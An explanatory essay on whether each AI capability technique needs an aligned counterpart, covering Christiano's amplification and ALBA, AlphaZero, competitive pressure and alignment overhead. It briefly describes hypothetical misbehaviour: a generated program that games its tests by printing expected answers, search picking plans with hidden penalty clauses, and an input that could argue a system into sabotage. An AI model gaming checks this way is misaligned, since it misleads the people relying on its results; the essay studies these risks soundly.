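# Does every technique that makes AI capable need an aligned counterpart?

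## Background: learning, search, planning and deduction in AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe their abilities to a few general techniques. A system may learn from data, search over options, plan by working out where its actions would lead, or deduce consequences from facts it already has. Most strong systems combine several of these. The differences between them matter in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI that tries to do what people want. From 2016 onwards, Paul Christiano and others argued that each powerful technique needs its own safe version. Christiano was a graduate student at Berkeley at the time and later led a language-model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI.

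### The four techniques

Learning means adjusting a program until it does well on examples, in the hope that it will also do well on new cases. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 X-rays, each labeled with a radiologist's diagnosis. The usual program is a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network turns an image into a probability of disease, and a loss function measures how far that probability is from the radiologist's diagnosis. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After enough rounds, the network can classify X-rays from outside the training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the patterns such a network picks out come from the training process rather than from a programmer.

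Search means generating options and keeping the one that scores best. For example, a language model can write 50 different programs that compute a payroll, and a developer can run them all against the same tests and keep whichever passes the most. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that gets the payroll right only 5% of the time will produce at least one correct program in 50 tries about 92% of the time. The gain comes from repetition and from tests that distinguish good programs from bad ones, without any improvement in the model. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score, whether a test, a learned model or a human judge.

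Planning is search over sequences of actions, using a model of the world to predict where each sequence leads. The chess program Stockfish is an example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the 2016 version worked. It scored a position with a weighted sum of hand-written features such as material, mobility and king safety. To choose a move, it followed the legal moves, the replies, and the replies to those, scored the positions they led to, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent always picks the most damaging reply (the minimax rule).

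Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black can choose between replies that leave White at +3 or −5. After B, Black's replies leave White at +1 or 0. Minimax assigns A a value of −5 and B a value of 0, so the program plays B. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions the program has to examine. If the program has already valued B at 0, and the first reply it examines after A leaves White at −5, it can reject A without examining Black's other reply.

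Deduction means deriving what follows from given statements or programs, without making any new observation. Take the claim that the square of an even number is even. An even number has the form 2*k*, its square is 4*k*², and that equals 2 × 2*k*², which is even. A mathematician can write this argument in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and a small checking program will then accept it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Finding a proof may take years. Checking one is mechanical, and it makes no difference to the checker who or what wrote the proof. (The guarantee covers the statement as someone formalised it, which may or may not be the statement they had in mind.)

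The borders between these are loose. Planning is a kind of search, and so, usually, is hunting for a proof.

### How AlphaZero combines them

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the standard example of a hybrid. It plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It starts with the rules of the game and a network with random weights, then trains in a loop.

1. The network takes a board position *s* and returns two things: a list of probabilities **p**, one for each legal move, and a number *v*, its estimate of how the game will end.
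2. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each line favours moves with a high probability in **p**, moves that have led to good positions on average, and moves that earlier simulations rarely tried. When a line arrives at a new position, the network values it, and that value feeds into the averages for the moves that led there.
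3. The number of visits each move received gives a second, better-informed set of probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero picks its move from **π**, and it does this for both sides until the game is over.
4. The rules supply the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

   *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

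In this formula, (*z* − *v*)² penalises the gap between the network's estimate and the actual result, −**π**ᵀ log **p** penalises differences between its move probabilities and those of the search, and *c*‖θ‖² penalises large weights. The next games use the adjusted network. A better network improves the search, and the network learns to imitate the search, so each keeps improving the other.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) arrived at much the same loop for the board game Hex, with the slow tree search as the "expert" and the fast network as its "apprentice". *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that both are useful because search finds strong moves from one position but learns nothing that carries over to another, while a network generalises across positions.

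The loop trained the chess program in nine hours, over 44 million games of self-play. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation, in which the program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so the network was evidently steering the search towards lines worth examining. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, because it used one design for all three games, though with a separately trained network for each.

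The network's errors in valuing positions also affect the search. Minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest errors up to the top of the tree, where they decide the move. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it examined below a move, so errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their combination of network and search succeeded when earlier chess programs that joined neural networks to alpha-beta search could not compete with faster, hand-written ones. The rules of the game also protect AlphaZero from the network's errors, because they determine exactly what each move does and who won, so every game ends with a correction from outside the network.

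### A language-model agent in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models working as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools, and runs a loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

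Learning produces the model in stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict text from the internet, which gives it broad knowledge but does not prepare it for a particular task. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely. The reward may come from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a second network trained to predict what people would prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code.

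Automatic checks are now used well beyond mathematics. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes training agents to operate Atlassian's business software, where the checker inspects the details of each command and the order of the commands. But the method depends on checks that need little compute, and some need a lot. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) deals with proposals for building better language models, where testing one proposal requires running a training experiment. It rewards the model according to a learned prediction of the experiment's result, and occasionally recalibrates the predictor against real runs.

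At run time the model first writes a chain of thought, often a long one, in which it breaks the problem into steps and compares possible answers. This amounts to planning and search in readable text, though some search may also happen inside the network's own computation, where it can't be read directly. The harness can add more search by sampling many attempts and keeping the best. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) formalizes this by defining the state as the history of the interaction so far and an action as a stretch of text, a code edit or a tool call. A reward model then scores an action or a whole sequence of them. Deduction comes in mostly through tools, since an agent can run a program to see its output or submit a proof to a checker.

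Language model systems are structured in a fairly similar way to AlphaZero. The model generates a first answer, sampling and long reasoning improve on it, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever scored well. The main difference is the evaluator. The rules of chess determine who won, but no such rules exist for a draft housing policy, so its score has to come from a reward model, a partial test or somebody's opinion.

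### Alignment, competence and Goodhart's law

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns only motives. An assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better information would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

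A system can also be competent without being aligned. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano gave the stereotypical bad case of a system whose goal is a future with many paperclips. Making that system more competent makes it worse for everyone else.

Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, and "trying" is one of its weak points. A system's motives may differ from the objective that its training optimised. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that is not what humans are trying to achieve.

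Evaluators face a separate difficulty known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well tracks it less well once people select hard for the measure. Exam results are a decent guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching to the exam. Similarly, one of the 50 payroll programs may compute nothing and just print the answers the tests expect, in which case it would rank first on the tests.

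To estimate the size of the effect, suppose each option's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-scoring of 100 options will then score about 3.5 units above the average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 units above average, so half of the apparent gain is error. Selection still helps in this case, and trying more options would help further. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, choosing the top scorer from many options favors those with large errors, and the winner may be hardly better than an option picked at random.

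### Amplification, distillation and ALBA

Christiano's proposal for training aligned systems takes its structure from AlphaZero's family. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) divides the training of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, into two operations. In amplification, the tree search calls the network many times to find a better move than the network would give in one call. In distillation, the network learns to predict what the search will choose, so that it can skip the computationally intensive search.

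Outside board games, a person can take the place of the tree search. Imagine a lawyer who has to judge a 300-page contract with the help of a model *A*₀ that is only good enough for short passages. The lawyer gives each chapter to a separate copy of the model, has further copies compare chapters for contradictions, and puts the answers together. Developers then train a new model, *A*₁, to give at once the judgement that the lawyer and the copies needed an afternoon to reach. For the next and harder job the lawyer works with copies of *A*₁. With *H* for the human overseer, each round is

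*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ)).

This loop appealed to Christiano because it does without the reward function that ordinary reinforcement learning optimises. It isn't clear where anyone would get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. Amplification must make a model more capable without changing its motives, and distillation must copy the result without introducing new ones. If both conditions hold in every round, a model that starts out aligned stays aligned as it improves. These conditions are demanding, and the analogy with Go does not ensure that they hold. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network tied to reality, while a person consulting copies of a model gets no such signal. A reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect.

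OpenAI ran the first experiments on five toy problems with known solutions, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The researchers withheld the solution and trained the model only on small steps, such as joining two short paths into a longer one. They used an algorithm in place of the human overseer, so the experiments tested whether a model can learn from its own assembled answers but could not test whether the process preserves human intentions.

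ALBA, which Christiano proposed in 2016, is an early and fairly explicit version of the scheme. A human trains a weak learner by rewarding its behaviour, then many copies of that learner help to supply the rewards for a somewhat stronger one, and the process repeats. Christiano also wrote the procedure as code, with stand-ins for the AI components that did not yet exist. The notes to that repository, *alba*, describe the system as theoretical and list "deal-breaking problems". They also describe ALBA as a candidate scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner, so it is a proposal about learning and offers no counterpart for search or deduction.

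## The argument and its premises

ALBA's restriction to learning soon drew criticism. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* (Taylor, 2017), under the heading "ALBA competes with adversaries who use only learning," alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argued that ALBA can reproduce an ability only where feedback explains it. Object recognition qualifies because someone can tell the system when it is wrong, but philosophy does not. People might also have good reason to think an AI is powerful without being able to explain its abilities as a product of learning. Its designers might have modelled it closely on the human brain, let it evolve in a single large world, or programmed it from an understanding of how reasoning works. ALBA offers no way to build an aligned system that could match any of these.

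Christiano agreed that AI has sources of power other than learning, but he thought learning was the most urgent to deal with and the hardest to make safe. In a later discussion he said he hoped for "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient", meaning versions that stay safe when combined. The best-known statement of the idea is in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He wrote that in the long run researchers should look for an aligned analog "for each powerful AI technique", one that performs almost as well as the original. At the time, he was trying to match only two forms of reinforcement learning: model-free learning, in which a system learns from rewards without predicting the effects of its actions, and the kind used in AlphaZero, which plans ahead.

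Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in a summary of amplification and distillation that training each learned part of an AI this way might produce a system that is both aligned and as good as the best available. This would work only if the builders also made the system's search and logic preserve alignment without losing performance.

Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, explains why a missing counterpart would matter. If safe AI does a job noticeably worse than unsafe AI, competition will push people towards the unsafe kind. Ideally, then, every unsafe technique would have a competitive safe version, including techniques that nobody has invented yet.

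### From several techniques to several counterparts

Put together, these statements suggest the following argument.

1. AI systems get their capability from several techniques.
2. A developer who has no safe version of one of these techniques must either do without it or use it unsafely.
3. Some developers will use it unsafely.
4. More efficient systems gain influence at the expense of less efficient ones.
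5. So each important technique needs an aligned counterpart, meaning a version that yields aligned behaviour and works nearly as well as the original.

In the last line, "needs" means needed to keep most influence over the future with people and with AI systems that try to do what people want. For that purpose, it isn't enough for safe AI to exist somewhere. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges each proposal on competitiveness as well as alignment for much the same reason, since doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't help.

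Even with that purpose supplied, the conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 to 4 show that aligned developers have to match what an unsafe technique can do, but not that they have to use a safe version of the same technique. The payroll model, for example, needs 50 tested attempts to reach 92%. If nobody can make that kind of search safe, but a better-trained model gets the payroll right 92% of the time on its first attempt for the same total cost, the developer loses nothing by giving up search.

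Something like this has already happened in chess. AlphaZero's learned network took over the job of Stockfish's hand-written features, and did it well enough for the program to win with far less search. Learning replaced one technique completely and reduced the need for another. (It did not remove it, since AlphaZero still searches.)

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no other aligned method can do what the technique does nearly as well and as cheaply. Whether this is true will vary from technique to technique, so it helps to keep three possible conclusions apart:

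- the universal version, on which every powerful technique needs an aligned counterpart;
- the no-substitute version, on which a technique needs one only if nothing else can cheaply replace it;
- the matching version, on which aligned developers must equal the capability of unaligned ones by whatever route they can find.

Premises 1 to 4 support the matching version. With the premise about substitutes added, they also support the no-substitute version. The universal version further requires that no powerful technique has a good substitute, which the chess example makes hard to believe.

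The no-substitute version has to consider the whole set of techniques that a developer gives up, because techniques can stand in for one another. Suppose a system that combines learning, search and deduction scores 100 on some task. If it loses either search or deduction, it scores 95, because the other covers most of the loss. If it loses both, it scores 60. Someone who checked the techniques one at a time would conclude that neither search nor deduction needs a counterpart, and a developer who then dropped both would be left with a score of 60. Small losses also add up. If four techniques are each replaced by one that keeps 95% of the performance, and the losses multiply, the system keeps about 81%.

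The universal version is too strong as a claim about what is necessary, but it is easier to defend as a research goal, which is how Christiano proposed it. He reasoned that an alignment scheme that forbids some technique will clearly be uncompetitive sometimes, but that it is very hard to say by how much, and people tend to guess optimistically. He also thought that a scheme able to cope with every technique researchers can foresee would have a better chance with the ones they can't. Taylor had some sympathy for this approach but saw that it might fail, because finding one good AI system may be far easier than finding a way to convert any unaligned system into an equally capable aligned one.

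The universal version also depends on how one counts techniques. A reinforcement learner could in principle learn to write and run any other kind of AI, in which case finding an aligned counterpart to reinforcement learning would mean finding one for every other technique too. Christiano answered that he wants an aligned version only of the optimisation that the learning algorithm itself carries out. He leaves out the problem that the trained agent would face if it later decided to build a new and dangerous kind of AI, which a well-meaning human engineer would face too.

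One reader of *Prize for probable problems* thought the scheme was held to too low a standard. A developer could give each copy of the model a larger piece of the task than Christiano's safety argument permits, and get a stronger system with almost the same design. The reader thought the aligned version should have to compete with that system too. Christiano's position was that he was competing with a particular set of techniques, and that people who find other ways to strengthen their AI have to deal with the consequences themselves. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but a rival who uses the stronger variant gains just as much from it even if it falls outside Christiano's set.

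### Two developers

Two hypothetical companies, Harrow and Finch, use AI to buy stock for supermarkets. Both use the same learned model, which is aligned in the sense that when a client asks for a purchasing plan, it tries to write one the client would want. Harrow carries out the first plan the model writes. Finch has the model write 1,000 plans, runs each through a program that forecasts profit over the next twelve months, and carries out the plan with the highest forecast.

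Many of Finch's plans are better. Others score highest because they commit the client to contracts with heavy penalties that start in the thirteenth month, after the forecast ends. Nobody at Finch intends this, and the model has no such goal. It happens because one of the thousand plans was of that kind and scored well. Harrow knows about the problem but has no fix, so it doesn't use search.

If the argument is right, Finch's clients report higher profits and Harrow's clients start to leave. Harrow can then copy Finch or shrink. Either way, most supermarket purchasing comes to follow plans that no client would have approved after reading them carefully.

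Several things could prevent this. If Harrow's model wrote first plans as good as the best of Finch's thousand, search would add nothing, and premise 1 would fail for this trade. Harrow might also find a substitute for search, perhaps by training its model on the records of unusually good human buyers. Or it might take a middle course, which premise 2 leaves out. It could search over delivery routes, where a program can check every cost, and leave the contracts to the unaided model. It could also have an experienced buyer read the winning plan before anyone signs it. Either would give Harrow part of Finch's advantage, so the strength of premise 2 depends on how large the remaining part is.

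Premise 3 would fail if a regulator required forecasts to cover the full length of every contract and checked that they did. Premise 4 would fail if the penalties ruined Finch's first clients and everyone else noticed in time.

The supermarket example is mild in this last respect, because the damage appears within about a year and falls on the people who chose the supplier. When harm takes decades to appear, or falls on outsiders, buyers have much less reason to go back to Harrow.

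### Will somebody use the unsafe version?

Premise 3 doesn't require anyone to be malicious. Christiano once called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, since people who could safely ignore their rivals could go slowly. But he then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without that pressure, because most people want to be richer next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

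Developers can also be wrong about what is safe. Another reader of the prize announcement worried that amplification looks plausibly safe even if nobody has solved its deeper problems, and that a government that fears losing a war may regard those problems as esoteric. A half-finished aligned counterpart could then tempt people who would have refused an obviously dangerous system.

One reply, described in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), is that safety is a capability like any other, that it improves with resources, and that customers will pay for it as they use AI for more critical work. The essay accepts that this is partly true but denies that the problem will solve itself. Harrow and Finch suggest the limits of this view. Clients will pay to avoid penalty clauses they can see, but they can't pay to avoid a defect that neither they nor the supplier can detect, and they may not want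 to if someone else bears the loss.

A more serious reply is that governments or companies could agree to hold the risky developer back. Taylor's 2017 essay deliberately caricatures the strategy behind Christiano's work as assuming, among other things, that powerful actors can't coordinate. Taylor thought they could, reasoning that altruism partly grows out of strategies for cooperating, so altruists ought to be better at cooperating than others.

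Christiano denied making the assumption. Even if the strong actors form a perfectly coordinated coalition, a weak actor who expects to gain from unrestrained competition will stay out unless the coalition offers it extremely generous terms. Christiano saw no way round this unless the strong actors use force, which he thought reasonably likely. He called alignment a first line of defence, or a complement to regulation, and accepted that good coordination can make up for technical weakness.

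This concession is large because if coordination can make up for a missing counterpart, no counterpart is strictly necessary, and the argument is then about how much society must give up for alignment. Christiano thinks society will be able and willing to give up something, but that coordination gets harder as the sacrifice grows. Enforcing coordination is already difficult within one country, and it is harder between countries because a government that slows its own AI industry risks falling behind one that doesn't. In the 2021 AXRP interview, he similarly said that if nothing else is comparably efficient, people have no nice way to opt out of using unaligned AI, and getting everyone to refrain may be very hard.

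The less a company loses by avoiding an unsafe technique, the smaller the fine needed to deter its use. Suppose unsafe search is worth an extra $5 million a year to Finch, and inspectors catch one violator in ten each year. The fine must then exceed $50 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If someone invents an aligned form of search that is nearly as good, so that the unsafe form is worth only $200,000 more, a fine of just over $2 million is enough. In general, the fine must exceed *g*/*q*, where *g* is the gain from the unsafe technique and *q* is the chance of getting caught. Alignment research lowers *g*, while inspection raises *q*. A weak regulator can therefore deter violations if the aligned counterpart is good, and a strong one can do so with a poor counterpart or perhaps none.

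The calculation leaves out actors whom nobody can inspect or effectively fine, such as a foreign military. Christiano's answer to Taylor was about these actors. Premise 3 seems to hold for them, and the smaller the gain from the unsafe technique, the less their choice matters to everyone else.

### Does efficiency bring influence?

How fast influence shifts depends on whether an advantage compounds. Suppose companies like Harrow begin with 90% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while companies like Finch begin with 10% and grow by 50%. Finch's group overtakes Harrow's during the tenth year. If an aligned form of search narrows the gap, so that Harrow's group grows by 20% and Finch's by 22%, overtaking takes about 133 years, which leaves much more time to find something better or pass a law. If Finch's group instead had a one-off gain that doubled its size, and then grew at the same rate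 as its rivals, it would hold about 18% of the market indefinitely.

A delay can matter as much as a difference in growth. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* describes a world in which the safe version of a powerful system eventually costs about the same as the unsafe one, but only the unsafe version exists for some dangerous period. During that period, premises 3 and 4 apply as if there were no counterpart.

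Efficiency is different from influence, though. Taylor objected that treating power as a single quantity is misleading. People with knowledge can be influential without many resources, and gaining resources can make someone's beliefs less accurate, because it gives others more reason to deceive them. Christiano replied that his notion of influence covers all of this. By being able to "win in a fistfight", he means being able to win every possible contest, including science, economic competition, persuasion and war. That protects premise 4 from Taylor's objection but makes the premise harder to apply, since a technique that helps a company sell groceries may not help it in a war or an argument.

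Property law can also weaken the link. Christiano has said that if everyone's possessions were really secure, people could opt out of the race and keep what they had. He doubts that they are, partly because most resources (he has space in mind) belong to nobody yet and will go to whoever gets there first.

Christiano examined premise 4 further in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence, such as money, that people can put to any use they later choose. If the assumption holds, humans can keep roughly their initial share of influence by copying whatever works. Because they have to copy strategies, the assumption fits the matching version of the conclusion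 better than the universal one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated these ideas with Christiano at length, pointed out that the assumption is really a goal, worthwhile only if it isn't too hard to achieve. Dai also doubted that equal tools would give equal results, because an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that users don't have to understand the strategy, because they can ask the AI to acquire flexible influence on their behalf and keep them in control of that influence. The AI can then work out whether this requires, for example, starting a car company.

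Christiano had a related worry that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even when an aligned one is available. Having an aligned counterpart for every technique would not stop them.

If matching unaligned AI turns out to be too hard, Dai thought people could instead work on gaining a lead large enough to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, or on getting the world's governments to coordinate. Christiano's comments on Nguyen's summary suggest that aligned systems could still be good enough to help people in important ways, even though they might not make full use of the available techniques, data and computing power. Nguyen's example is a system that cannot act in the physical world but proves theorems better than people do, and so helps them design a safer and more powerful successor. Similarly, Harrow's model might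 be much worse than Finch's at buying groceries and still help somebody work out how to search safely.

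## What counts as competitive

Harrow could survive with a product slightly worse than Finch's, but not with a much worse one. The argument therefore depends on how much worse an aligned system can be and still count as competitive. Christiano has given more than one answer, and "worse" can mean several things.

### Four standards for overhead

Suppose the cheapest system that reaches some level of capability costs *U* when its builders ignore alignment, and the cheapest aligned system at that level costs *U* + *h*. The overhead is *h*. It may consist of computing power, data or staff time, and it will usually change as systems become more capable. From strictest to loosest, the candidate standards are:

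- zero overhead: *h* = 0 at every level of capability;
- fixed overhead: *h* never exceeds some set amount, however capable the system;
- sublinear overhead: *h*/*U* tends to 0 as *U* grows;
- constant factor: *h* never exceeds some set percentage of *U*.

Three hypothetical alignment methods show how much these can differ. The first has a fixed overhead of $0.5 million, the second has an overhead that grows with the square root of *U* (sublinearly), and the third always adds 10%.

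| Unaligned cost | Fixed | Square root | Constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.5 million (50%) | $0.5 million (50%) | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | $0.5 million (0.5%) | $5 million (5%) | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $0.5 million (0.005%) | $50 million (0.5%) | $1 billion |

A developer who compared the methods on $1 million systems would pick the 10% method, which is by far the most expensive for a $10 billion system.

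Christiano chose the sublinear standard in 2017. He would call an alignment strategy a success if the fraction of resources used for alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. In a discussion with Dai, he first asked for a constant amount of extra work, then withdrew that requirement as too strong.

He has not always held to the sublinear standard. In the Arbital essay *Scalable AI control*, he wrote that a technique that made future AI 1% harder to deploy "would seem great". A permanent 1% overhead is a constant factor, so it fails the standard, though a developer would be unlikely to lose a market because of it. In *AI control on cheap*, also on Arbital, he suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or maybe twice as much. He still recommended aiming for no overhead, because he expected many designs with apparently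 minor inefficiencies to turn out completely impractical.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, thought a market would tolerate less. He wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to another supplier. The two estimates are compatible because Christiano was counting on some ability to coordinate, while Leike was describing a market in which nobody enforces a standard. Leike accepted far more overhead where there are no customers to lose. If using AI for alignment research would cost 1% of the budget for a new system, an overhead of 1,000% on that research would bring it to only 11%.

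### How the overhead could stay small

Christiano hopes that people can supervise a powerful AI carefully with only a small fixed overhead, because the AI needs careful supervision only in training. The overseer might spend hours reviewing a decision that the AI made in a minute, and consult AI assistants hundreds of times. Once the AI has learned to predict what such an overseer would approve of, it can act at full speed without one.

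Training would still be expensive if the overseer had to judge everything. Christiano suggests combining a cheap reward *R*, such as the money an action earned, with the overseer's full judgement *A*. The AI receives *R* on every trial. On a random fraction ε of trials the overseer also works out *A*, and the AI receives a correction of (*A* − *R*)/ε. Its average reward is then

*R* + ε × (*A* − *R*)/ε = *A*,

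so on average it trains on the full judgement. If a trial costs $1 and a review costs $200, reviewing everything brings the cost to $201 a trial. Reviewing one trial in 1,000 brings it to $1.20.

The corrections are noisy, because each one is then 1,000 times as large as the gap between *A* and *R*. Christiano thinks ε can be small if the easy-to-compute reward is already a good guide, or if the gap between *A* and *R* is fairly easy to learn, though he admits that he can't state the second condition rigorously. Finch's profit forecast is a good guide to most plans but very misleading for a few. If one plan in 1,000 hides a penalty clause, and an experienced buyer reviews one plan in 1,000, the buyer will see a hidden clause about once in a million plans. The corrections are right on average, but the AI may train for a very long time before it learns anything about penalty clauses. Reviewing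 the most informative plans would help, if somebody can identify them.

Christiano also argued that an aligned system only a tenth as efficient as its unaligned rival could still be useful as the overseer for a faster one. Its inefficiency would then make training more expensive without slowing the finished product. This works only if the faster system learns to do what the overseer wants, rather than picking up another motive that earns the same approval.

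### Training, performance and time

A single figure for *h* can hide where the loss occurs. Hubinger separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

A method can be competitive in training but not in performance, or the reverse. Hubinger thinks that imitating human language, as one form of amplification does, is probably an efficient way to train an AI for general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. But the finished system would still perform poorly at decision-making if hard problems need flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by dividing the work into parts. Training competitiveness also depends on how far ahead a team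 is, since a six-month delay would use up only half of a one-year lead but would put a team with a one-month lead behind.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes time from performance and cost. In one scenario, an AI that reaches a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A rival system twice as capable and half the price then loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another scenario, AI comes to dominate the economy over several decades, and a 100-day delay hardly matters, but small differences in cost and performance do. Kokotajlo rated amplification as decent on time and weaker on the other two, so it would suit the sudden scenario better than the gradual one.

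Leike proposes measuring an aligned model's lost performance by how much extra compute it needs at run time to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the overhead is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the overhead is 30%. (Leike puts this at 40%, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model also writes.) The method is convenient, but it relies on search being safe, because it uses search to make up for a loss in learning. It also gives no figure for tasks the aligned model never gets right.

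### What a missing technique costs

Take a system that spends 60% of its compute on learning, 30% on search and 10% on deduction. Suppose the aligned versions of these need 5%, 100% and 0% more compute for the same results. The total is

0.60 × 1.05 + 0.30 × 2.00 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 1.33

times the original cost. Search accounts for 30 of the 33 extra points. Making aligned learning free would bring the total down only to 1.30, while halving the overhead on search would bring it to 1.18.

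An overhead of 33% is within what Christiano thought society could tolerate, but well above what Leike thought a market would. It fails the sublinear standard if the percentages stay the same as the system grows. The proportions may also change. If search came to take 90% of the compute, learning 8% and deduction 2%, the overhead would rise to about 90%.

Now suppose nobody has a safe form of search, however much overhead is allowed. We can no longer add up the overheads, because there is no figure for search. The payroll model from earlier succeeds 5% of the time on one attempt and 92% of the time with 50 tested attempts, so giving up search divides its success rate by about 18. On a harder task, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it takes 2,500 attempts to reach 92%, and giving up search divides the success rate by more than 900. The factor grows with the difficulty of the task, so no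 single number works for every task. A better-trained model could recover some of the loss, but the amount of extra training needed would vary with the task.

This is why a rule against using technique X fails the strict standards. X will be by far the most efficient method for some task, and avoiding it there will add a large overhead. How much this matters overall depends on how common and valuable such tasks turn out to be, which Christiano thinks people can't judge in advance.

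The history of chess programs supports his view. In 2016, a ban on neural networks in chess programs would have seemed to make the best programs no weaker, since programs that used them could not compete with hand-written ones. A year later, the same ban would have excluded AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish, a leading hand-written program.

### What an aligned system has to match

Overhead is always relative to another system. In the slides for his 2017 talk *Scalable AI control*, Christiano calls that system the benchmark. He requires an aligned analog that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the benchmark's ingredients improve. He also notes that each possible AI poses a different problem.

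In practice Christiano picks a concrete design that may well be unsafe as a benchmark, works out how it could cause trouble, and looks for a safer variant. His best-known benchmark is an AlphaZero-like planner that searches for actions people would rate highly. With a fixed benchmark, a proposal can clearly fail, but there is also a limit to what it has to achieve. For example, Christiano doesn't require amplification to solve a task that a reinforcement learner can't.

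Dai didn't think this excused anything, because no task is known to be beyond reinforcement learners in general. In principle, they could run any other kind of AI. Dai also saw no clear line between the thinking a trained agent has learned to do and an AI technique it is emulating.

Christiano says he has to match only the optimisation done by the learning algorithm itself. To decide which problems to leave out, he imagines replacing the agent with a trustworthy or very clever human, or a large group of them. If they would face the same problem, it lies outside the task he has set himself.

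The test works well for an agent that is considering building another AI. It is harder to apply to a skill that people have but cannot explain. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses an example he credits to Dai. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence without being able to say how. They can use this knowledge only when they read the whole sentence.

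Amplification may keep translators from seeing a whole sentence. Christiano worries that some inputs, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project, could turn a helpful person into an unhelpful one. His remedy is to divide every request into pieces too simple to carry such an attack, which makes the translation worse. After enough rounds of this, Christiano writes, the system may know no French at all and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

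Dai concluded that amplification could be aligned if it used small pieces, or match the best available performance if it used large ones, but could not do both. Dai therefore suggested that it would be "cheating" to exclude from the comparison a rival who lets the translators read whole sentences, because aligned AI could then use techniques that its competitors are not allowed to use.

Christiano answered that copying human expertise is a different source of ability from reinforcement learning, and has its own dangers. He compared it to using an AI design found in a message from aliens. He granted that his definition of alignment would count the resulting harm as an alignment failure, but thought it fair to set that harm aside because a bad source can mislead people with or without AI. He also hoped that an amplified system could learn French from the outside world, as long as it weighed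 the benefits of each source against the risks. Dai doubted this because the system would again have to choose between large pieces of outside material, which may carry an attack, and small ones, which leave out what it needs to learn.

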